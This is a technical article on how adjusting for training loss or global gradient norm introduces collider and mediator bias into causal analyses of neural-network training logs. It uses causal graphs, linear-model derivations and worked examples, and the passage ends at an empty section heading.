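# Collider and mediator bias from adjusting for loss and gradient norm in causal analyses of model training

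## What it means to adjust for loss or gradient norm

Collider bias and mediator bias are errors in causal analysis that arise when an analyst estimates the effect of one variable on another while holding fixed a third variable that the supposed cause influences. People who study how neural networks train can easily make these errors, because almost everything else in a training run affects the training loss and the global gradient norm, which training logs usually contain. The training loss is the average prediction error on the batch of data that a training step uses. The global gradient norm is the length of the vector of all parameter gradients at that step.

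Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a higher learning rate makes a model's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) grow. Loss also varies across her runs, so she adds it to the regression to compare runs at the same loss. But the learning rate and the random draw of each batch both affect the loss. Holding the loss fixed may therefore remove part of the effect she wants to measure, and it may also create an association between learning rate and batch draw that training did not produce. Statisticians, epidemiologists and social scientists developed the theory of both errors, mostly for studies of patients and wage earners. No published study appears to have measured either error directly on real training logs.

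### What a training step writes to the log

Training a neural network changes its many adjustable parameters, called weights, in small steps. At each step, the program runs the model on a batch of examples (the forward pass) and averages the prediction errors into the training loss. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. Many programs next apply gradient clipping, which scales the gradient down if its norm, or length as a vector, exceeds a set threshold. Finally, the optimizer, usually Adam for language models, uses the gradient to update the weights, and the learning rate controls the size of the update. An example in the documentation of PaddlePaddle, a deep-learning library, runs these operations in this order. In PyTorch, another widely used library, the clipping function `torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_` treats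 all the gradients as a single vector and rescales them in place. It returns the norm from before clipping, so that is what a log of the returned value contains.

The order of operations fixes the direction of the arrows. Loss and gradient norm at step t both come from the weights as they stand at step t and from the batch at step t. The learning rate comes in only afterwards. It cannot touch the loss of its own step, and it reaches the loss of step t + 1 by way of the weights:

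- weights(t) and batch(t) → loss(t)
- weights(t) and batch(t) → gradient norm(t)
- gradient(t), optimizer state(t), learning rate(t) and weight decay(t) → weights(t + 1)

There is no arrow from the loss to the gradient norm, even though the gradient is the derivative of the loss. Adding the constant 5 to the loss function raises every logged loss by 5 and leaves every gradient unchanged. The two numbers move together because they share causes. The ordinary update doesn't use the logged loss, so the logged loss affects training only when a person or a script acts on it, for instance by ending a run or by a rollback, which means resuming from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and discarding the steps after it. The gradient norm affects training directly when clipping is on, because it then determines how much of the gradient reaches the optimizer.

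The most immediate influence on both loss and gradient norm is batch difficulty, meaning how hard a batch is for the current model to predict. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on adapting language models to Cantonese, describes training a dense model of 8 billion parameters and a larger mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each word) on the same data in the same order. In both models, the gradient norm before clipping rose above the threshold of one at the same few steps. The developers infer that particular batches caused these peaks. That is reasonable, but the peaks also came at the same point in training in both runs, so a run with reshuffled data would be a stronger test. Raising the learning rate made the peaks taller but did not change the steps at which they occurred.

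The learning rate otherwise acts with a delay, through the weights that earlier steps produced. In the mixture-of-experts runs, the overall size of the weights shrank by 0.030% at the lowest learning rate and by 0.116% at one five times higher. The developers attribute the shrinkage to weight decay, which pulls each weight slightly towards zero at every step. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) cites the result that the weights settle at a size proportional to the square root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay. The gradient norm also responds to weight decay and learning rate. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tracked it while changing only weight decay, with the maximum learning rate fixed, and again while varying the learning rate, which it names as another key factor. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase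 Near the End of Training* (2025) traces a late rise in the norm to an interaction between weight decay, the learning-rate schedule and normalization layers, which rescale activations inside the model.

Batch size affects the two numbers unequally. At given weights a larger batch leaves the expected loss where it was and only reduces its scatter. The gradient norm does tend to fall. If the examples are independent draws, the expected squared norm of the batch gradient is

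‖g‖² + tr(Σ)/B

where g is the gradient over the whole data distribution, tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients of single examples, and B is the batch size. When g is small the noise term dominates, and the logged norm then reflects the batch size more than anything that the model still has to learn. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the gradient in a similar way for a model's output layer, into a part that comes from the mismatch between model and data and a part that comes from randomness in the labels. Its analysis links the gradient norm for a given token (a word or piece of a word) to how frequent that token is early in training, and to batch size late in training, when larger batches go with smaller norms. The result concerns one layer, so it supports the general formula without proving that the global norm follows it in practice.

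The rest of the run's history is stored in the weights and in the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, which scale the next update. An analyst who holds the loss or the gradient norm fixed therefore holds fixed a joint effect of the batch, the weights and, indirectly, every setting of the run.

### Causal graphs and open paths

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Labeling each variable with its step number, as in the list above, keeps the training loop from creating a cycle in the graph. The missing arrows are strong assumptions. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) points out that leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no causal relationship to the other.

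Every causal graph is built from three patterns. In a common cause, A ← C → B, the confounder C affects both A and B, so they correlate even though neither affects the other. Training progress is often a confounder. Over a run, the loss falls and many other quantities drift, so the loss correlates with almost anything that has a trend. Holding C fixed removes the correlation between A and B, which is why adjustment has a good reputation.

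In a chain A → M → B, A affects B through M, which is called a mediator. For example, the learning rate affects the size of the weights, which affects the gradient norm. Holding M fixed again removes the correlation between A and B, but this time the correlation came from a real effect of A on B.

The common effect, A → C ← B, behaves the opposite way. C is a collider because two arrows point into it. A and B can be independent, but holding C fixed makes them dependent, a phenomenon also called "explaining away". Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, retell a standard teaching example in which some party guests later have a fever, either from tainted sandwiches or from a flu they brought along. The two causes are unrelated, but among the feverish guests, those who skipped the sandwiches must have had the flu. Likewise, if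 the gradient norm is high at some step and the batch is easy, the weights were probably in a bad state. Pearl (2013) mentions in a footnote in *Linear Models* that experienced journal reviewers were still rejecting papers because they did not believe that such a bias could arise.

The three patterns combine into one rule about paths. A path is a sequence of variables in which an arrow, in either direction, connects each variable to the next. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression Coefficients*, states the rule for a set Z of adjusted variables. Z blocks a path if it contains a variable that is not a collider on that path, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants (the variables it affects, directly or through others). Otherwise the path is open and can carry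 an association. For a total effect, the usual choice of Z follows Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that Z block every path starting with an arrow into the cause and contain nothing that the cause affects.

A variable can be a collider on one path and something else on another, which makes loss and gradient norm awkward to adjust for. Let X be the learning rate, U batch difficulty, M the gradient norm and Y some outcome in the log. M is a mediator on the path X → M → Y and a collider on X → M ← U → Y. The same log can contain both paths, and adjusting for M affects both. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) discusses each path as a separate textbook graph and classes M as a "bad control" in both.

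The clause about descendants matters in practice because training logs contain many effects of the loss, such as a smoothed loss curve, a flag that marks a loss spike (a sudden, usually short jump in training loss), and the decision to roll back. Course notes from UC Davis give a medical parallel in which a study admits only parents who are not grieving. Grief depends on whether the child lived, so the study has partly conditioned on the child's survival without anyone recording it. A descendant carries some of the information in the collider, so holding the descendant nearly constant holds the collider roughly constant.

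### Regression, matching, stratifying and filtering

An analyst can adjust for loss or gradient norm without including either in a regression. She can match on loss by comparing checkpoints from two runs at the same loss. A plot with loss instead of step number on the horizontal axis invites the same comparison by eye. She can stratify by sorting steps into bins of gradient norm and looking within each bin. She can also filter the data by dropping steps on which clipping was active, cutting out the stretch around a spike, or leaving out runs that diverged. If the training program deletes the discarded steps after a rollback, the log is already filtered when she opens it.

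All of these are forms of adjusting, also known as conditioning. Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, explained controlling, stratifying and selecting to sociologists with a single graphical account, and Nguyen and colleagues likewise call the bias from any of them "collider bias". Schomaker makes the same point about analysing only the people who agreed to answer a survey. The term "selection bias" refers to the filtering case, where inclusion in the data depends on an effect of the variables under study, which is why *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* treats it as a type of collider bias.

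The forms differ in the size of the bias, and sometimes even in its sign. In a linear model, Pearl notes, the association between X and Y comes out the same at whatever level one holds M. A threshold spoils this. Take two independent yes-or-no variables, a high learning rate and a hard batch, and a filter that keeps only the steps whose gradient norm exceeded the clipping threshold. Let the chance of exceeding it be 2% with neither, 10% with either one alone and 80% with both. (These percentages are invented for illustration.) By the formula of Nguyen and colleagues, the odds ratio between the two causes in the filtered data is

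p₀₀ p₁₁ / (p₁₀ p₀₁)

where each p is the chance that a step with that combination of causes passes the filter. Among the clipped steps this gives 0.02 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.10) = 1.6, so high learning rates and hard batches seem to go together. Among the unclipped steps it gives 0.98 × 0.20 / (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.24, and they seem to avoid each other. In the complete log the odds ratio is 1. Had the chance with both causes been 50%, the bias among the clipped steps would have vanished, because each cause would then multiply the risk by five and the pair by twenty-five, with no interaction on that scale. The unclipped steps would still show a negative association.

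### A linear model for the cases

For most purposes a linear model is enough to see how large the damage can be, and a single one covers a wide range of situations:

M = aX + uU + e

Y = cX + bM + dU + e′

X is the driver of interest, for example the learning rate. M is the variable the analyst holds fixed, either the loss or the gradient norm. Y is the outcome. U is an unmeasured cause of both M and Y, typically batch difficulty. X and U are independent, each with variance 1. The noise terms e and e′ are independent of each other and of X and U, and e has variance s².

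The independence of X and U is easy to defend when the data order is random, but U needs a careful definition. A batch's difficulty for the current model depends on the learning rate, which helped shape that model, so U should represent how hard a batch is compared with other batches at the same weights. Additivity is also an assumption. The taller peaks at higher learning rates in *CantoneseLLM v2* look more like a product than a sum. If so, M should be the logarithm of the gradient norm.

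The total effect of X on Y is the whole change in Y that follows a unit change in X. Substituting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives

Y = (c + ab)X + (bu + d)U + be + e′

and the total effect is c + ab. The part c is the direct effect, the part that does not run through M. The part ab runs through it. Because X is independent of U, e and e′, a plain regression of Y on X recovers c + ab with no adjustment at all.

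Now add M to the regression. U is missing from the data, but X and M together contain information about it. Subtract from M the part due to X, and what remains is M − aX = uU + e. This remainder has variance u² + s² and covariance u with U, so the best linear guess of U is

u(M − aX) / (u² + s²)

Put this guess in place of U in the equation for Y and collect terms. The coefficient of M becomes b + du/(u² + s²), and the coefficient of X becomes

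c − adu/(u² + s²)

Adjusting for M removed the mediated effect, ab, and added a second term that does not correspond to any effect of X. Shimokawa proves a general theorem that implies the same expression. When no back-door path into X is open, the bias in the coefficient of X is the negative of the product of the bias in the coefficient of M (here du/(u² + s²)) and the effect of X on M (here a). The proof requires linearity but not normally distributed data.

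A few invented settings, all with a = s = d = 1, show what the formula can do:

| Role of M | b | c | u | Total effect of X | Coefficient of X after adjusting for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Collider only, X has no effect on Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Collider only, X has a real effect on Y | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mediator and collider | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

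When u = 0, the adjusted coefficient equals the true direct effect, and reporting it would be a mistake only if it were presented as the total effect. When b = c = 0, the adjusted coefficient is nonzero even though X has no effect on Y. When X has a true effect of 0.5, the same adjustment gives a coefficient of zero. In the last row, X raises Y, but the adjusted coefficient is negative.

The pure collider also has a simple form as a correlation. Holding M fixed, the partial correlation between X and U is

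−au / √((a² + s²)(u² + s²))

which for a = u = s = 1 is −1/2. Two variables that are independent in the full log acquire a substantial negative correlation merely because someone held their common effect constant. The sign follows from the signs of a and u: if X raises M and U lowers it, the correlation turns positive. The bias in the effect of X on Y is largest, for given a, d and s, when u = s. It fades when U hardly moves M. Perhaps less obviously, it also fades when U swamps the noise, because M − aX then reveals U almost exactly and the regression comes close to adjusting for U itself.

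The same algebra settles what happens when the analyst adjusts for an effect of M. Let W = M + w, where w is independent noise with variance t². A smoothed or noisily measured loss is roughly of this kind. Repeating the calculation with W in the regression gives, for the coefficient of X,

(c + ab) − k(ab + adu/(u² + s²)), with k = (u² + s²)/(u² + s² + t²)

The expression in brackets after k is the full shift from adjusting for M. Because k is between 0 and 1, adjusting for W shifts the estimate in the same direction but by less. In the last row of the table, t² = 1 gives k = 2/3 and a coefficient of 0.03, two thirds of the way from 0.7 to −0.3. The partial correlation between X and U is −1/3, weaker than the −1/2 from adjusting for M.

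Pearl derived the special case in which M is only a mediator. Cinelli and colleagues describe that case as partially controlling for the mediator, but Shimokawa thinks this description is misleading, at least for linear models. He attributes the bias to the combination of two open paths. One follows the arrows from X to the adjusted variable W (X → M → W), and the other is a back-door path from W to Y (W ← M → Y). He says the same mechanism operates when an analyst adjusts for a collider. The disagreement is about classification and does not change any numbers, but it is relevant to the logged loss. The logged loss has no effect on the next update and is best thought of as a W, a noisy measurement of a state of the weights that does have effects.

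### Total effect, direct effect, prediction

Whether to report 0.7, 0.2 or −0.3 depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know how raising the learning rate will change Y needs the total effect, which includes the effect of the resulting changes in loss and gradient norm. She gets this total effect, 0.7, without adjusting for M.

Someone else may want to know how the learning rate affects Y other than through the gradient norm. Adjusting for M seems necessary to estimate this direct effect, 0.2, but the formula shows that it works only if a, d or u is zero. This means that either X does not affect M, or M and Y have no unmeasured common cause. The second condition is hard to meet in training logs, because batch difficulty raises the loss, often raises the gradient norm, and probably affects many other metrics from the same step. The gradient norm and the loss also differ in whether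 an experiment could hold them fixed. A program can rescale every gradient to a set length, so an effect with the gradient norm held constant corresponds to an experiment that someone could run, but there is no comparable way to set the loss while leaving the weights and the data unchanged.

Timing alone doesn't determine whether to adjust for a variable, although a common rule of thumb is to adjust for everything measured before the intervention and nothing measured after it. Cinelli and colleagues give examples of later variables that are harmless to adjust for, such as an effect of X that has no other connection to Y, and of an earlier variable that causes bias when adjusted for. The earlier variable is a collider that shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y, a structure called M-bias after the shape of its graph. The loss just before an engineer lowers the learning rate could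 be such a collider if she reacted to events that also affected that loss. Nguyen and colleagues report that statisticians still disagree about whether M-bias is large enough to justify abandoning the convenient rule. For variables scaled to variance 1, a formula in Pearl gives the bias as −γ₁γ₂/(1 − γ₁²), where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how strongly the collider shares hidden causes with X and with Y. If both are 0.3, the bias is about −0.10, which many analysts could accept, but if γ₁ is 0.8 and γ₂ is still 0.3, it is about −0.67.

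Adjusting for something that the outcome affects also distorts the estimate. If Y is the size of the weights, the loss at the next step is partly an effect of Y, so holding that loss fixed distorts the estimated effect of X on Y, even though the loss is not on any path from X to Y. Cinelli and colleagues note that if X has no effect on Y, this adjustment leaves the estimate at zero. The adjusted estimate can therefore still be used to test whether an effect exists, but not to measure its size.

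Someone who only wants to forecast Y from the log should include M and every other variable that helps. In *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024) reserve the term "predictive inference" for work that aims to predict or describe, and whose estimates need no causal interpretation. With the invented numbers from the last row of the table, the unexplained variance in Y, excluding e′, is 2.5 with X alone and 0.5 with X and M. The regression that includes M forecasts Y much better even though it gives the learning rate the wrong sign, so a better fit is not evidence that the adjustment was right.

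## The gradient norm is a sum, so holding it fixed ties its parts together

Suppose an analyst has a log of each layer's gradient norm at every training step. On steps when layer 12 has a large gradient, layer 20 usually has one too, and she wants to know whether activity in layer 12 drives activity in layer 20. Some batches produce large gradients everywhere, so she adds the global gradient norm to her regression to remove this overall scale. But the global norm includes both layers' gradients, so when it is held fixed, a larger gradient in one layer must be offset by smaller gradients in the others.

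### Layers under a fixed total

The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared entries, so the squared global norm N² is the sum of the squared layer norms:

N² = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K

where L_k is the squared gradient norm of layer k. Some training software relies on this. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) describes ghost clipping, a method that finds the gradient norm of a single example by adding up the layers' contributions, without storing the whole gradient. The sum makes N² a collider by arithmetic, whatever the model or the data:

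- weights(t) and batch(t) → L₁(t), …, L_K(t)
- L₁(t), …, L_K(t) → N²(t)
- gradient of layer 12(t) → weights of layer 12(t + 1) → L₂₀(t + 1)

No causal arrow joins the gradients of two layers at the same step. In a linear layer, the weight gradient from one example is the product of the layer's incoming activations and the error signal that reaches it in the backward pass. Neighboring layers share these signals, but the backward pass doesn't use one layer's weight gradient to compute another's. A correlation between their gradients within a step therefore comes from shared causes. One layer's gradient can influence another layer only through an update, which takes effect from the next step on.

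Call the layers alike if every L_k has the same variance and every pair has the same covariance. A linear regression of L_k on N² then has the same slope for every layer. The slopes must add up to 1, because the layers add up to N², so each slope is 1/K. Apart from a constant, what remains of each layer after the adjustment is

R_k = L_k − N²/K

These remainders sum to zero, so their sum has zero variance. If each remainder has variance v and each pair has covariance c, then Kv + K(K − 1)c = 0, and the correlation between any two is

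c/v = −1/(K − 1)

The adjusted correlation does not depend on the raw correlation. With 32 alike layers, it is −0.03 whether the raw correlation was 0 or 0.8. Dividing each squared layer norm by the squared global norm gives the same correlation if the layers are interchangeable, because the shares add up to 1.

Whether losing the 0.8 correlation is a mistake depends on the question. Suppose the correlation came from batch difficulty, which raised all 32 layers equally. The average over the layers then tracks batch difficulty closely, so adjusting for the total nearly removes a confounder. An analyst who asks whether layer 12 drives layer 20 gets an answer of about zero, which happens to be right. If she had asked whether the layers share a driver, the adjustment would have removed the correlation she was looking for. A value near zero is also no evidence against influence, because she would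 get −0.03 even if every layer influenced every other layer equally.

The induced correlation is small for 32 alike layers because each contributes so little to the total. It grows when a few layers dominate. For independent layers with variances v₁, v₂, … and total variance V, the correlation between layers i and j after adjusting for N² is

−√(vᵢvⱼ / ((V − vᵢ)(V − vⱼ)))

If two layers have variance 10 and thirty have variance 0.1, then V = 23 and the correlation between the two high-variance layers is −10/13, or about −0.77. This is the ordinary formula for a collider with two causes, with the thirty low-variance layers acting as noise. The table compares several invented 32-layer cases and also shows the effect of adjusting for the sum of the other thirty layers instead of the full total.

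| Layers | Raw correlation of the pair | After adjusting for the full total | After adjusting for the other thirty layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike and independent | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| All alike, with a shared driver | 0.8 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Equal variances, only this pair linked | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| Pair dominates, all independent | 0 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Pair dominates, only this pair linked | 0.8 | −0.18 | 0.8 |

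In the last row, a strong positive correlation turns negative. Leaving the two layers out of the total avoids the negative correlation that comes from fixing a sum, and still removes most of the effect of a cause that all layers share. This is safe only if neither layer affects the other thirty, an assumption that is reasonable within a single step but less so over many.

The problem remains when one layer is measured a step later. If the two dominant layers are independent but layer 20's squared norm has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value at the next step, then adjusting for N²(t) gives a correlation of about −0.65 between L₁₂(t) and L₂₀(t + 1). An analyst could easily read this as one layer suppressing the other after a delay.

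Gradient norms differ widely between layers in real networks. *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping* (2025) reports that the largest layer gradient norm in transformer-style networks is well over ten times the smallest. *Taming LLMs by Scaling Learning Rates with Gradient Grouping* (2025) found smaller norms in the embedding and early layers of a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters than in its deeper layers. The induced correlation depends on how much the squared norms vary from step to step, not on how large they are. But if the standard deviation of a squared norm is proportional to its size, a tenfold difference in norm means a hundredfold difference in squared norm and a ten-thousandfold difference in variance. The invented layers with variances of 10 and 0.1 would differ in norm by a factor of only about three. The correlation of −0.77 is therefore not an extreme case, provided that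 only a few layers have norms near the top of the range.

### Signal and noise under a fixed total

The expected squared norm is also the sum of a signal term and a noise term, which matters even when per-layer gradient norms aren't available. It equals ‖g‖² + tr(Σ)/B, where g is the true gradient, Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients, and B is the batch size. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei used this formula in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) to separate the true gradient from the noise. If the batch is drawn without replacement from D examples, 1/B becomes 1/B − 1/D, which is nearly the same when D is much larger than B.

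Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logged squared norm is 2 and the variance tr(Σ) is 1,000. At a batch size of 1,000, noise contributes 1 and the squared true gradient contributes the other 1. At a batch size of 2,000, noise contributes only 0.5, so the squared true gradient must contribute 1.5. An analyst who compares steps with the same logged norm would find that doubling the batch size goes with a 50% larger squared true gradient. But the batch size does not affect the true gradient at given weights. The association appears because she selected steps with a squared norm of 2, and at the larger batch size those are steps where the weights happened to have a larger true gradient. If the batch size stays at 1,000, the same restriction ties the true gradient to the variance, so when the squared true gradient rises from 1 to 1.5, the variance must fall from 1,000 to 500. Both ties are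 looser in a real log because single logged values scatter around their expectation.

Measuring the norm at two batch sizes with the weights unchanged separates the terms. In the example, the squared norm would be 2 at a batch size of 1,000 and 1.5 at 2,000. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by 1/1,000 − 1/2,000 gives the variance of 1,000, and the true gradient's squared norm follows by subtraction. Training on several processors provides both measurements with little extra computation, because each processor computes a gradient on its own part of the batch before the program averages them. The estimates are noisy. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared batch sizes of 1 and 64 on saved checkpoints of the OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and averaged over 4,096 batches to get a stable answer. An ordinary log has only one norm per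 step, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, made the separation for 433 training runs and published both terms along with the loss. Their runs cover image classifiers, image generators, and GPT-style language models with up to a billion parameters. They report the ratio tr(Σ)/‖g‖², known as the gradient noise scale, which can be read as a batch size: when B equals the noise scale, noise makes up half of the expected squared norm. In general its share is

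noise scale / (noise scale + B)

In well-tuned language-model runs, the noise scale ended between about 0.5 and 1 million tokens. By this formula, noise would make up 79% to 88% of the squared norm at a batch size of 131,072 tokens, and 19% to 32% at 2.1 million tokens. Both batch sizes are within the range of those runs. Two runs with the same logged norm can therefore differ in whether it is mostly noise or mostly signal.

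The learning rate also changes the mixture. With the model and batch size fixed, Aach and colleagues found that scaling the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 moved the noise scale by nearly an order of magnitude. They explain that a learning rate too small for the batch size inflates the noise scale. If the batch size initially equals the noise scale, a tenfold rise in the noise scale raises the noise share from 50% to 91%. Runs with different learning rates but equal gradient norms would then have very different true gradients. The noise scale also rises as the loss falls during training. McCandlish and colleagues observed this in several kinds of model in 2018, and the newer data extend the finding to transformers.

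At equal loss, however, Aach and colleagues found roughly the same noise scale in models of different sizes. Adjusting for both loss and gradient norm at one batch size therefore nearly fixes both terms, because the loss roughly sets their ratio and the norm sets their sum. Little variation in the true gradient would remain for any other variable to explain.

### Whether the norm does anything to training

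None of these correlations requires the global norm to affect the run. In plain gradient descent it clearly does, because the size of each update is the learning rate times the gradient norm. Adam's update to each weight is instead

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of that weight's gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient in the run were ten times larger, m and √v would both be ten times larger, and their ratio would stay the same. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) shows that this invariance is exact when ε is zero and that a positive ε perturbs it smoothly. The effect is usually small. In a model with 379 billion parameters, a global norm of 1 corresponds to a root-mean-square gradient of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per weight, over a hundred times the usual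 ε of 10⁻⁸. The effect is noticeable for weights with gradients much smaller than that.

A sudden change in scale doesn't cancel completely, because m and v discount past gradients at different rates, set by the constants β₁ and β₂. In *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026) derived a lag term proportional to the difference between the two memory times and to the relative rate of change in the gradient's size, so it vanishes when β₁ and β₂ are equal. On gradients from real training, they found that the term contributed substantially when the constants differed.

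Suppose one weight's gradient is 1 for a long time and then jumps to 10 for a single step. Plain gradient descent makes an update ten times as large at that step. With Adam at β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the update is only 1.8 times as large. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models, it shrinks to 0.78 of its usual size, because the jump raises √v by a larger factor than m. A lasting change in the gradient norm has almost no effect on Adam's updates, while a brief one has a reduced effect whose direction depends on β₁ and β₂.

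Adam removes the gradient's overall scale but does not even out the contributions within it. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports training on three data sources with different numerical scales. Under a loss that preserved those scales, Adam cancelled the overall increase in gradient size, yet the high-scale source still converged first and the low-scale source last. This spread persisted when the researchers matched the gradient norms, so the gradient's composition affected the outcome even with its norm held fixed.

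### Clipping gives the norm an effect

Gradient clipping adds an arrow from the gradient norm N(t) to weights(t + 1), which Adam alone nearly removes. When the global norm N exceeds the threshold C, the program multiplies every gradient by C/N before Adam receives it. How often this happens varies from run to run. The K2-Horizon family consists of six open language models, the largest with a nominal 375 billion parameters, which trained in two phases on different data mixtures. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that the clipping threshold for the largest model was 1.0, and that clipping engaged on about 1.5% of executed steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. An automatic monitor could also return the run to an earlier checkpoint, but it used only the training loss. The logged norm therefore had many causes but hardly any effects on at least 98% of steps. Adjusting for it on those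 steps blocks almost no causal path and opens every path on which it is a collider.

Few steps are clipped, but they are the ones with the largest gradients, and on them the norm is a mediator between layers. A spike in layer 12 raises N, which lowers the factor that multiplies layer 20's gradient. *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026) describes this effect in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The models are trained with privacy guarantees, and the program clips each example's gradient separately. Gradient spikes in the parameters that process the conditioning input (extra information that steers generation) push the total norm over the threshold, and the single clipping factor then shrinks the gradients of all other parameters too. One layer can therefore affect another through clipping, and the analyst who asked whether one layer drives another would block that path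 by adjusting for the global norm.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. Some released models contain rare tokens whose embeddings (their input vectors) shrank almost to zero during pretraining. In gated models, a family of alternatives to the standard transformer, one such token can inflate the embedding gradient by more than thirty orders of magnitude. Once any entry exceeds 1.84 × 10¹⁹, its square is too large for a 32-bit number and the computed global norm becomes infinite. The clipping factor is then zero, which sets every layer's gradient for that batch to zero. When they continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, this happened on about 20% of steps, without an error message. On those steps, Adam still updated the weights using its stored averages and weight decay.

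Their remedy also tests the causal graph. They clipped the embedding gradient separately from the rest, which removes the arrow from the embedding's norm to the other layers' updates, and the lost updates returned. Such an intervention is much better evidence that one layer affects another than any regression on the log. The overflow is an artifact of number formats, but a fairly common one. Among the gated models in their survey with separate input and output embeddings, 20 of 38 contained tokens that could trigger it.

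### Norms from after clipping

PyTorch's clipping function returns the norm from before clipping, and K2-Horizon's developers also reported that value. A program that computes the norm after clipping records the smaller of the norm N and the threshold C. With a threshold of 1.0, norms of 1.1 and 50 are both recorded as 1.0. In a run like K2-Horizon's largest, more than 98% of the entries would be correct, but the errors would all fall on the clipped steps, which matter most to someone investigating instability. Adjusting for this truncated norm holds the true norm roughly fixed below the threshold but not at all above it, so a regression over the whole log mixes steps with strong collider bias and steps with little.

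The problem is worse when layer norms are recorded after clipping, because clipping itself fixes the sum of their squares. Suppose that layers 12 and 20 have squared norms of 0.5 and 0.4, the remaining layers add 0.1, and the clipping threshold C is 1. If layer 12's squared norm jumps to 8.5 while nothing else changes, the total becomes 9 and the gradient norm becomes 3. Clipping then multiplies the gradient by 1/3, which divides each squared norm by 9. The recorded value for layer 12 rises from 0.5 to 0.94, while the value for layer 20 falls from 0.4 to 0.04, although layer 20's gradient did not change before clipping. On clipped steps, the squared layer norms add up to C². If the K layers are statistically alike, the squared norms of any two will therefore have a correlation of −1/(K − 1) across those steps, even before the analyst adjusts for anything.

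No published analysis appears to have compared layer correlations with and without this adjustment on a real run. The OpenGNS data separate signal from noise but are not broken down by layer. K2-Horizon's developers released training logs, the training data and 380 checkpoints, and their own analysis uses the global gradient norm. Researchers could still obtain the layer norms by loading a checkpoint and running the backward pass on many batches without updating the weights. Only the batch would vary, so drift over training could not cause any correlation, and each pass would give the unclipped gradients of every layer.

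## Learning rate, weight decay and the late rise in gradient norm

In some long training runs, the gradient norm rises near the end while the learning rate and the loss both fall. The falling learning rate may cause this rise. If so, the gradient norm is a collider between learning rate and batch difficulty, and adjusting for it distorts an estimate of how much the falling learning rate lowers the loss. An analyst might still add the norm to her regression because she takes the rise for an unrelated disturbance that happened at the same time.

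### How a falling learning rate can raise the norm

Aaron Defazio worked out a mechanism for the late rise in gradient norm in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*. An earlier paper, *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020), had studied how weight decay affects gradient norms, but Defazio argues that its theory does not explain why the norms rise.

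His explanation starts from normalization layers. If a layer's output goes straight into a normalization layer, doubling all of the layer's weights θ doesn't change the normalized output, because the normalization divides the factor out. The loss then depends on the direction of θ and not on its length. Moving along θ therefore doesn't change the loss, so the gradient g is at right angles to θ. Doubling θ also halves the gradient, because a step of a given length turns a longer vector through a smaller angle.

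A step at right angles to the weights makes them longer, by Pythagoras, while weight decay makes them shorter. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length of the weights and removes about 2ηλ‖θ‖². The length stops changing when the two amounts are equal:

2ηλ‖θ‖² = η²‖g‖²

‖g‖ / ‖θ‖ = √(2λ/η)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the ratio settles at 0.045. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 raises the ratio to 0.14, which is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as high. As a schedule lowers the learning rate towards zero, the value at which the ratio settles rises without limit.

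How much of this shows up in the gradient norm depends on the optimizer. In plain gradient descent, a tenfold cut in the learning rate divides the weight norm by 1.8 and multiplies the gradient norm by 1.8, so the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm rises by a factor of 3.2. Most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of passing it through Adam's rescaling. The size of its updates hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the weights settle at a length proportional to √(η/λ). *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives from this that the gradient norm should be proportional to √(λ/η). A tenfold cut in the learning rate would then raise the gradient norm itself by a factor of 3.2, provided that the weights keep roughly the same direction and have time to settle at their new length.

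### Experiments and a correction

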